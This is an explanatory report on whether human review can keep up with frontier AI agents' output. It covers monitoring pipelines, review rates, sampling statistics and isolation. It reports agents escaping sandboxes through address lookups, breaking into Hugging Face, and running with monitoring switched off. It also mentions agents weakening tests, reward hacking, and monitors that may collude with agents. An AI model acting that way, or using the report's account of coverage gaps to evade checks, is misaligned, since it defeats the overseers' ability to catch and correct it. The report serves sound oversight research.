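# Can Human Review Keep Pace with AI Outputs and Training Data, and What Does Isolation Change?

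## What is human review of an AI system, and how is it connected with isolation?

Human review of an AI system means that a person reads and judges a model's output, a record of its actions or a piece of its training data. For example, an engineer might check code that a model wrote before adding it to a product, or a safety researcher might read a session log to find out whether the model cheated on a test. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now produce far more of this material than their staff can read. These companies review a small part of it themselves, leave most of the reading to other AI systems, and try to confine the models so that unnoticed mistakes do little damage. This confinement is called isolation, and it includes any arrangement that restricts what can enter or leave the place where a model runs.

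A team's review capacity is the number of items it can judge properly in a given time. This can be much lower than the number it approves, since a person can click "approve" several hundred times an hour without judging anything.

### How developers make a model, and what agents do

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of mostly web text, called the pre-training corpus, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, along with many habits that no one chose individually. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour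 more likely. A task together with its tools and grader is called an RL environment. For example, an environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests, with a reward for each test that passes. If the tests are poorly written, the model can learn to pass them without repairing the program, which researchers call reward hacking.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The transcript of a session is the full record of the agent's reasoning, where available, its tool use and the results. AI companies sell agents and also use them for much of the work of building the next model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide that work into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing research code, generating and filtering pre-training data, and supplying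 the reward signal in later training. Decision-making means choosing research questions and approving steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. They read the public evidence as showing that the companies have handed nearly all execution to agents and are quickly handing over review, while people still make the major decisions.

How closely a person follows the work varies a good deal. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Anthropic's definition of tasks that its model Claude "leads", in which the model completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They point out that a person can do all of this without understanding what the model made. Approval without that understanding does not count as review in the sense used here.

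### Where and when a person can review

A person can review what goes into a model, what it does while it runs, or the outputs that people use.

The inputs are the pre-training documents, the RL environments with their graders, and whatever web pages, files and messages an agent reads during a task. Unreviewed input is material that reaches a model without any person having read it, and most input is unreviewed. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that gets into a trained model may escape detection, and that removing it means training again. Because agents now generate and filter some of the training data, output that nobody read can become unreviewed input for the next model.

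While a model runs, the first reader is almost always a monitor, an automated system, usually an AI model itself, that reads transcripts and flags those that may contain unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that acts as reviewer, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring finds something worrying. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch for research jobs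 that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but an agent can do a lot in the half hour before that decision.

Outputs are the most familiar case, because reviewing them resembles what editors and senior engineers have always done. Someone reviews code before merging it, or a research finding before believing it and acting on it. But people are reading less of even this work. The creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, describes a stage of adoption in which automated systems check the work and people manage "by exception only", and he places Anthropic at that stage.

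At any of these points, the timing of the review matters as much as the reading itself. Review before an action takes effect can stop a bad action, but every action under review has to wait, and the delays add up. Review afterwards lets the work run at full speed, but any damage the reviewer finds has already occurred, so this approach is tolerable only where someone can undo the damage. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an agent may need to take too many risky steps, or take them too fast, for a person to judge each one beforehand.

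Reviewers must also decide how much to read. Reading everything works for small quantities. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common a fault is, but will usually miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred thousand sessions. Reading only the flagged items directs reviewers to where the problems probably are, but makes them dependent on the monitor. Recall is the share of real problems that a monitor or reviewer catches, and precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real problems. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 10 real problems, and a monitor flags 40 transcripts, 8 of them correctly. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 20 percent. A person who reads all 40 flagged transcripts can work out the precision but not the recall, because the two missed problems are among the 9,960 transcripts that nobody read.

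One way to look for problems a monitor has missed is to sample what it let pass. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity that clears its first screen on for further checking, although the next checker is also an AI model. It also reports that the company's frontier RL runs and internal coding traffic skip the first screen. Another way is a seeded-flaw test, which works on both human reviewers and monitors. The tester plants known problems among real items and counts how many the reviewers catch.

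### Isolation, its degrees and its two directions

The smallest unit of isolation is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to confine a model's code and actions. It is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. OpenAI calls this "workload isolation" and requires it for anything that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. Its separate "network isolation" keeps riskier work away from the internet. OpenAI says it designed the network controls so that one compromised component does not by itself open a way out.

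Network isolation comes in degrees. A filtered network allows only approved destinations or kinds of traffic. An offline web cache goes further and replaces the live web with stored copies of its pages, which a model can browse without contacting a real site. OpenAI built an "offline world" of this kind for frontier training, in a year when its agents had broken into outside systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that agents there keep their browsers, computer-use tools and code environments and lose only the live internet. The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a system has no network connection to the outside. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler explains that an air gap would require research teams to move to the data centres.

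These arrangements can be combined, as when a cache sits inside a sandbox behind a filtered network. News reports about training "without the internet" make it easy to confuse a cache with an air gap. An air-gapped system has no network connection, but OpenAI's offline world had one in September 2026, when, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model found a way out through a misconfigured address-lookup service.

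Developers isolate some models more than others. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives as one reason for treating research separately that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at public release. As a model gets closer to real work, monitoring takes over some of the role of containment.

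Isolation also works in two directions, and a barrier can be good in one and poor in the other. Outward isolation stops a model from affecting the world, for example by attacking a website or sending out private files. Inward isolation stops outside material from affecting the model, such as a poisoned training document or a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents. An offline web cache gives strong outward protection because the model cannot damage a site it cannot reach. Its inward protection is much weaker because strangers wrote the cached pages, which are as unreviewed as the live ones unless somebody has read them. The main gain is that cached pages don't change, so a checker can review them in advance and know that the model will use the same version. An office agent that reads only vetted company documents but can email anyone is the opposite case, with inward isolation and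 hardly any outward isolation.

### Who decides what crosses the boundary

A perfectly sealed system would be useless, because data and tasks have to get in and results have to get out, eventually including the trained model itself. So someone or something must decide what crosses the boundary, and that decision is a form of review. Isolation moves review to the boundary and changes when it has to happen.

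*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines isolation with human review on a small scale. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it may read files, edit within one specified folder and run local commands. It needs the user's permission for anything else. Some users tire of the constant requests and switch to a mode with no restrictions, so asking too often can leave them with no protection. OpenAI therefore had a second agent review the requests. In an illustrative snapshot from inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and ran without approval. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

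The two savings in those numbers deserve different amounts of trust. The sandbox removed 93 percent of the decisions without any human or machine having to judge an action, so that saving depends on how well the sandbox contains the agent. The second agent then cut 720 requests to 3, which is reliable only if its judgement is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the use and the settings.

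Many of the 9,280 actions could be edits to the user's own code, which the sandbox permits because an edit inside a folder does no immediate harm. But the code still needs human review when someone merges it and runs it elsewhere.

Human review can wait until after an AI system acts if isolation keeps its mistakes from spreading, provided that the review happens before the results leave the isolated environment. Otherwise, review has to happen before the system acts. If an agent deletes a database in a sandbox, an engineer can restore the copy and read the transcript the next morning. If it deletes the live database or publishes the contents, a review the next morning is too late to prevent the harm. Amodei and colleagues describe the same idea as "bounded exploration", using the example of a small drone that can try things out freely when it is far enough from the ground for a person or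 a safer program to have time to rescue it.

### An older name for the problem

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave the field the term "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want the user to be satisfied after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. They therefore use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on those may sweep the dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues treat human attention as a "limited oversight budget" and ask how best to use it. Their main proposal is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, and must use them to learn which substitute signals it can rely on in the rest. Those episodes can be chosen at random, or the agent can request the ones that would teach it most. As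 a first experiment, they suggest showing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes to see whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in all of them.

The term's emphasis later shifted from quantity to difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both concerns, citing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

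Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes. If they are right, the 2016 version describes the current problem better than the 2022 one, since a competent engineer could judge most pieces of this work in an afternoon, but reviewers do not have time for all of them. However, the 2016 proposal applies only in part, because it concerned feedback for training, where a lesson from one episode in ten can improve behaviour in the other nine. Reading some sessions does not similarly help a reviewer find a single break-in in the sessions she has not read.

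## How much do developers produce, and how much of it do people review?

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. If they worked around the clock, they worked 720,000 hours a day, as many as 90,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, and that monitoring on that platform sends about 50 cases a week to people.

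Nearly all figures on output and review come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three kinds of measurement: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and their monitors, object that companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. The numbers below are good enough to show orders of magnitude but are a poor basis for ranking companies.

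### What the agents produce

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. By November the share had passed 90 percent, according to an Anthropic announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

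In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research employees in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The eightfold figure is still more useful for planning review, because reviewers have to read all the code, whether or not it adds to productivity.

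Engineers in mid-2026 merged eight times as much code as engineers did in 2024, and Claude wrote 80 percent of it. For every line an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer in mid-2026 therefore merged at least six that no person had written. People who write code read it attentively as they work, but when Claude writes it, the only person who ever looks at it may be a colleague who skims the change before approving it.

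Agents also do much of the work besides writing code. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its research tasks on a six-step automation scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Mint reports that in August 2026, AI did at least large parts of the task in over 90 percent of the work, and that it led 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues add that agents generate data and environments for testing other models, then filter and summarise the results.

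OpenAI instead measures running time in agent workdays, each of which is eight hours of continuous running by one agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its research organisation had 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, there had been fewer agent workdays than human workdays. OpenAI counts most but not all use of coding agents, and it uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

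In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. Outside accounts cite its figure of 5.7 but disagree about what it measures. Pistillo and colleagues give it as 5.7 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. For someone who works five days out of seven, that is about 8 per working day. The ratio has therefore grown since August by a factor of 1.8 on the first reading or 2.6 on the second. On either reading, agents run for far longer than people work, but the 5.7 may not have the same denominator as the earlier 3.1.

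The work is also unevenly spread. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 4 agents at once, and over 10 percent ran at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, up from a little over $600 and $7,000 in mid-August. Spending is a rough guide to volume because newer models can cost more per token. If it is approximately right, a researcher at the 90th percentile has about ten times as much agent work to check as the median researcher, without any more time to check it.

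Much of this output needs checking. OpenAI estimates that in October agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March. Success rates were much lower for some kinds of work, at 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users and, according to iXBT, 29 percent for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. Infobae reports that some of the company's researchers complained of "AI slop" that someone has to review closely before they can scale it up.

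The companies learn how well their agents perform largely from other models that read the transcripts. For its September report, OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether sessions had succeeded. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge its own sessions. This is a reasonable way to follow a trend across many sessions.

### How long would it take to read?

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of studies of reading rate. At that speed, a person who reads for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 28.6 million words, or roughly 38 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token.

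OpenAI's largest publicly described agent run dwarfs this. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics asks, roughly, whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a resolution of the problem that a computer had verified. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company used around 10,000 coordinated agents, which ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. The calculation runs as follows:

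- 130 billion tokens × 0.75 = 97.5 billion words
- 97.5 billion words ÷ 238 words a minute = about 410 million minutes, or 6.8 million hours
- 6.8 million hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = about 3,400 person-years

Pistillo and colleagues estimate 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. The same reading speed would give that range with a working year of about 1,500 to 1,950 hours.

Each of those agents produced about 41 tokens a second on average, nearly eight times as fast as a person reads. To keep up with all of them during the run, OpenAI would have needed about 78,000 people reading without a break for 88 hours.

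Many of the tokens presumably went into attempts that the agents abandoned, and a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on the final argument and its machine check. The full total matters for checking whether any of the 10,000 agents did something it shouldn't have along the way. The reading-time estimate is probably too low for that, because Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose. People read code and mathematics more slowly, and a reviewer has to judge the text as well as read it.

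The same calculation can be applied to training data. In 2024, Meta disclosed a pre-training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models. That is 11.25 trillion words, or about 394,000 person-years of reading. Llama 3 is now an old model, but its corpus was already far too large for people to read in full. The corpus is about 115 times as large as the output of the Navier–Stokes run, so a group of as many agents as in that run, working without a pause, would write as much in 14 months.

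Everyday research is harder to measure this way because OpenAI reports its agents' running time, not their tokens. If they wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents, 5.7 agent workdays would produce about 6.7 million tokens, which would take a researcher 44 full working days to read. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, so the real volume could easily be a tenth of that, but reading one day's transcripts would still take more than four working days.

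### From the monitors to a human reader

Both companies deal with this by having AI systems read first and pass a small share to people. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every action by agents on the company's main platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, none of which a person had to judge beforehand.

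An offline monitor then examines what the agents have already done, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually or across several agents, which a check on single actions would miss. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter these flags and summarise the transcripts. The highest-priority cases go to people, who read about 50 a week, or about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

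According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, the reading usually happens within a week of the session, or within a few days for a recently deployed model. By then the agent's actions have already taken effect, so only the online monitor can stop them.

OpenAI aims to bring people in sooner. Its monitor reads the full history of a session, reportedly within 30 minutes of its end, and staff then have a half-hour deadline for serious alarms. In a September 2026 incident, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began.

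Some activity never enters either pipeline. Anthropic's figures leave out its other platforms, and OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings. Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2026 OpenAI report about agents that launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Nobody can flag or escalate transcripts from those sessions, and they are missing from the total used to calculate a review rate.

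### How Apollo Research derived the shares

Pistillo and colleagues combine these disclosures to estimate how much agent activity reaches human safety reviewers. Their OpenAI figure rests on the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. They infer from it that the monitors escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding transcripts for review (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000).

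The range spans a factor of ten, as expected when the total is known only to the nearest order of magnitude. For example, 1,000 escalations would be 0.01 percent of 10 million transcripts but 0.001 percent of 100 million. The figure also predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring coverage after that incident, so the current share could be different.

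Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number of flags. If 100,000 flags a week are one to two in every thousand transcripts, the weekly total on that platform is between 50 million and 100 million. People at Anthropic read fifty of these, which is between one in two million and one in a million.

The inferred total is somewhat hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other figures. Thirty thousand agents running day and night work about 5 million hours a week, or three to six minutes per transcript if there are 50 to 100 million transcripts. A billion decisions a month is roughly 225 million a week, or between two and five per transcript. Those are very short sessions for agents that supposedly do hours of work alone. There may be a simple explanation, such as long jobs that split into many brief sessions run by sub-agents, or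 a narrow definition of "decision". But the flag rate and the weekly number of flags may also cover slightly different sets of transcripts, in which case the real total could be well below 50 million.

The conclusion would hold even if the total were ten times smaller. The average session would then last between half an hour and an hour, which sounds more like the agents that Anthropic describes. People would be reading between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of transcripts, or at most one in 100,000. This is presumably why Pistillo and colleagues use the more cautious "less than 0.01 percent" in their summary, a figure that also covers the top of their range for OpenAI.

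OpenAI's share is between 10 and 200 times as high as Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because the two figures count different things. OpenAI's counts transcripts that monitors escalated, from coding agents only, in a period that ended by March. Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read on one platform in the summer. More false alarms from a monitor would also raise OpenAI's share without making anyone safer.

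Pistillo and colleagues give shares only for these two companies, so their estimate does not cover how much people read at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The gap is significant because they also say that the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control involved all the leading companies.

### Reading that the shares leave out

The shares count only dedicated safety review. They exclude cases where an engineer reads her agent's changes before merging them, or a researcher stops an agent halfway and corrects it. Pistillo and colleagues specify "dedicated human safety review" in the body of their report, but in the summary they claim more loosely that human personnel review less than 0.01 percent of internal agent activity, which is almost certainly false if taken literally.

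There is plenty of evidence that people read agents' work while directing it. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review code that they used to type. An Anthropic study of employment at the company, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, found that Claude sessions are waiting for a person around 80 percent of the time. The person is surely reading for some of that time, though the agent may just as well be waiting for its next task while the person is away.

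This everyday reading only partly makes up for the lack of safety review, because the engineer is checking whether the code works. A safety reviewer would look for things the agent shouldn't have done along the way, such as using a password it found or weakening a test. If the program runs, the engineer has little reason to search a transcript of several hours for such actions.

Routine code review is also becoming harder to keep up with. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to give eight times as much code the same attention. In response, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. In a document about an earlier model, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic also acknowledged that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". It expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI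 development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Less formal kinds of checking seem to be shrinking too. Teams at OpenAI have held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. OpenAI reports that in 2026 attendance fell at several of these, one team stopped holding them, and posts to a main internal support channel declined. The company sees this as a gain because agents now solve these problems faster. But office hours also meant that a second person looked at the experiment, and a colleague helping to fix a crash sometimes notices that the data are wrong.

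Agents also do some of the monitoring now. Among the task types for which OpenAI gives success rates, agents do best at monitoring training runs, with a 79 percent success rate. People who would once have followed a run's progress themselves now often read an agent's account of it.

### Could they read more?

People at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week, though they may be able to read more. Pistillo and colleagues use that figure as the processing rate when they imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. They concede that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, which deserves more weight than they give it. If a transcript takes an hour, one person could read 50 in little more than a working week, and 25 people could clear 5,000 in five weeks. That is far less than two years, though still too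 slow to contain a live incident.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged transcript and works 40 hours a week, Anthropic would need about 420 people to read all 100,000 weekly flags. At an hour each, it would need 2,500. Those are large departments, but a company of Anthropic's means could hire them if it thought the flags were worth reading. It leaves most flags to AI as a matter of cost and priorities. No realistic amount of hiring would let people read the unflagged sessions too. Even at ten minutes each, reading all 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts would take about 200,000 to 400,000 people.

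Hiring would also have to keep pace with the agents' growing output. OpenAI reports that the documented workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. According to iXBT, agent running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays a day, with most of the increase in the few months after May. The two figures cover different periods, and the workweeks include a lot of research that doesn't involve reading transcripts. Still, if a review team grows by three quarters while the agents' running time grows elevenfold, it will read a smaller fraction of the agents' work every month unless its members read faster, though monitors could choose better transcripts for them.

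## How does limited review capacity limit oversight?

A small random sample of transcripts can show reviewers what is common, just as a poll of a thousand people can estimate a national vote. But it will almost certainly miss the far rarer things that safety reviewers are often looking for. So they let monitors choose which transcripts they read, and what they find depends heavily on how well the monitors choose.

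### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 transcripts at random and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad transcripts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 5.8 percent, so the true rate could still be that high. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit as about 3/n after n clean transcripts.

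Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts for Anthropic's main platform. If the total is 75 million, a random sample of 50 with no bad transcripts is still compatible with up to about 6 percent being bad, or 4.5 million a week. A full year of clean weekly samples, 2,600 transcripts in all, would lower the bound to 0.12 percent, which is still about 87,000 a week. The full-year figure also assumes that the agents behaved the same way all year. If the company replaced the model in September, transcripts from the spring are weak evidence about the new one.

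The reviewer also has to recognise a bad transcript when she reads it. If we assume she notices only half of them, her 50 readings count as only 25, and the bound doubles to about 12 percent.

Reviewers would have to read about 3 million transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs once in a million transcripts. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that would take a million hours, or 500 people reading full-time for a year. At 50 transcripts a week, it would take more than 1,100 years.

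Random samples are much better at finding habits than one-off events. Suppose agents weaken a test in 5 percent of sessions. A reviewer who reads 50 random sessions then has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one case, whether or not any monitor looks for that behaviour. OpenAI also uses random sampling at an earlier stage, where an AI model does the reading. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the company's monitoring, explains that OpenAI is still assessing whether its first screen can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5 percent of the activity that the screen doesn't flag to the next checker. If the screen misses something that happens once, the sample has a 1 in 20 chance of including it, but that rises to a 95 percent chance of including at least one example if the same thing happens 59 times.

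AI systems select the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week, choosing the cases they rank as highest priority. These transcripts are more likely to reveal serious problems than a random sample would be. But because the sample isn't random, reviewers can't use it to put a limit on how many bad transcripts are among the millions that nobody reads, even if all 50 turn out to be harmless.

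### Detection when people read only flags

When people read only flagged transcripts, several things have to go right before anyone finds a problem. A monitor has to cover the session and flag it, the flag has to reach a person, and that person has to recognise the problem. The chance of detection is the product of the chances at each step:

detection = monitoring coverage × monitor recall × chance that a flag reaches a person × reviewer recall

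Because the factors multiply, their product can't exceed the lowest of them. Suppose a company has 75 million transcripts a week and its monitor flags 0.15 percent of them, the middle of Anthropic's reported range of one to two per thousand. In this example, 75 of the transcripts are seriously bad, the monitor covers every transcript and has 90 percent recall, and people read 50 randomly chosen flags and catch every problem in them. None of these assumed figures was measured at any company.

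- 75 million transcripts × 0.15 percent = 112,500 flags
- 75 bad transcripts × 90 percent = 67.5 bad transcripts among the flags
- 67.5 ÷ 112,500 = 0.06 percent of flags are real
- 50 flags × 0.06 percent = 0.03 bad cases found a week

The reviewers would find one serious case about every 33 weeks. In a year with 3,900 serious cases, they would have a one in five chance of finding none. This happens even with an excellent monitor and perfect reviewers, because only one flag in 2,250 reaches a person.

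A few changes to the example show which factors matter most:

| Change to the example | Serious cases found a week |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 |
| Monitor recall rises from 90 to 100 percent | 0.033 |
| People read 500 random flags instead of 50 | 0.3 |
| A ranking makes real cases 100 times as common among the 50 | 3 |
| A perfect ranking puts only real cases among the 50 | 50 |

When people can read only a tiny share of the flags, the order in which the flags are ranked matters most. Ranking can change the result here by a factor of more than 1,600. Having ten times as many readers improves it only tenfold, and a better monitor makes almost no difference.

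At Anthropic, other AI systems do this ranking by filtering the flags and summarising the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". The filtering must be far better than random selection, or there would be little point in having people read the results. Without a test, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's reviewers are closer to the top or the bottom of the table.

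Ranking by AI also adds steps at which a real case can be missed. OpenAI's system has up to four automated layers before a person receives an alert. If each layer passed on 95 percent of the real cases that reached it (an assumed rate), 81 percent would get through all four. According to Diario TI, OpenAI tunes its first layer to catch as many cases as possible, which produces false alarms that the later layers must filter out. This is sensible, because a later layer can correct a false alarm but never receives a case that the first layer dropped, apart from the random 5 percent.

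The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows what can happen when there is no monitoring coverage. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that the missing coverage mattered more than any weakness in the monitors, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

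Better coverage might not have been enough, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a separate cybersecurity tool had already alerted the company on June 27. Responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The tool worked and the alert reached people in time, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it, which shows that the last factor in the product can also be zero.

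OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every RL run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, and most workloads for somewhat weaker models.

The share of all activity that a monitor covers can overstate the share of misbehavior it covers. Suppose that monitors cover 90 percent of sessions, but half of the bad sessions happen in the other 10 percent. Then monitors cover only 50 percent of bad sessions, and that is the figure to multiply by recall when estimating how many are caught. This could easily happen if an agent that wants to misbehave avoids the monitored settings or turns the monitoring off. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". They also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents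 they watch, or even collude with them. Recall measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too high for deliberate ones, and multiplying it by coverage would make oversight look safer than it is.

Testers could measure the product of these factors directly, without knowing the value of each one. Pistillo and colleagues propose a seeded-flaw test, which would plant flaws across all agent activity, including unmonitored activity, to find the share that neither monitors nor people catch. The planted flaws would have to resemble what a real misaligned agent might do.

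### How many reviewers would it take?

A company could avoid relying on the ranking if people read every flag. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each item and reads for 40 hours a week, they can review 120 items a week. At that rate, reading Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags would take about 830 full-time reviewers, and reading 75 million transcripts would take about 625,000.

Assuming each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, reading all the flags would cost about $250 million a year and reading all the transcripts almost $190 billion, so only reading the flags is realistic.

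The main obstacle to reading the flags may be finding qualified reviewers rather than paying them. A reviewer must understand AI research code well enough to tell whether a change to an evaluation script is sabotage or a repair, and the same companies want people with that skill for research. Reviewers also can't read attentively for 40 hours a week. If they can manage 25 hours (an assumed figure), the work requires about 1,330 reviewers instead of 830.

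The work would also be tedious. If 0.06 percent of flags are real, as in the earlier example, a reviewer would find a real case about once in every 1,700 flags, or once every 14 weeks, and spend the rest of the time confirming that nothing was wrong.

A company could use fewer reviewers by giving each item less time. At one minute per flag, 42 people could look at all 100,000. They would catch the obvious cases, but someone who skims a session of several hours in a minute is mostly judging the AI-written summary at the top. Shorter reviews raise one factor in the detection product, the chance that a flag reaches a person, but lower another, reviewer recall. The company would need to measure both to know whether detection had improved.

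### Queues and bursts

Even a team with enough reviewers on average can fall behind, because alerts don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random times, their review times vary widely, and a single reviewer takes them in order. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a reviewer can handle 50 cases a week. If 40 arrive in an average week, each takes 1/10 of a week, or half a working day, from arrival to completion. If 49 arrive, each takes a whole week. An increase of less than a quarter in the workload makes the delay ten times as long. More even review times can cut the time cases spend waiting by up to half, but the delay still rises steeply near full capacity. A team that wants quick answers therefore has to leave some of its reviewers' time unused, which is hard to justify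 to a manager who sees them idle.

Once cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. If 60 cases arrive each week and reviewers can handle 50, the backlog after a year is 520 cases, more than ten weeks of work.

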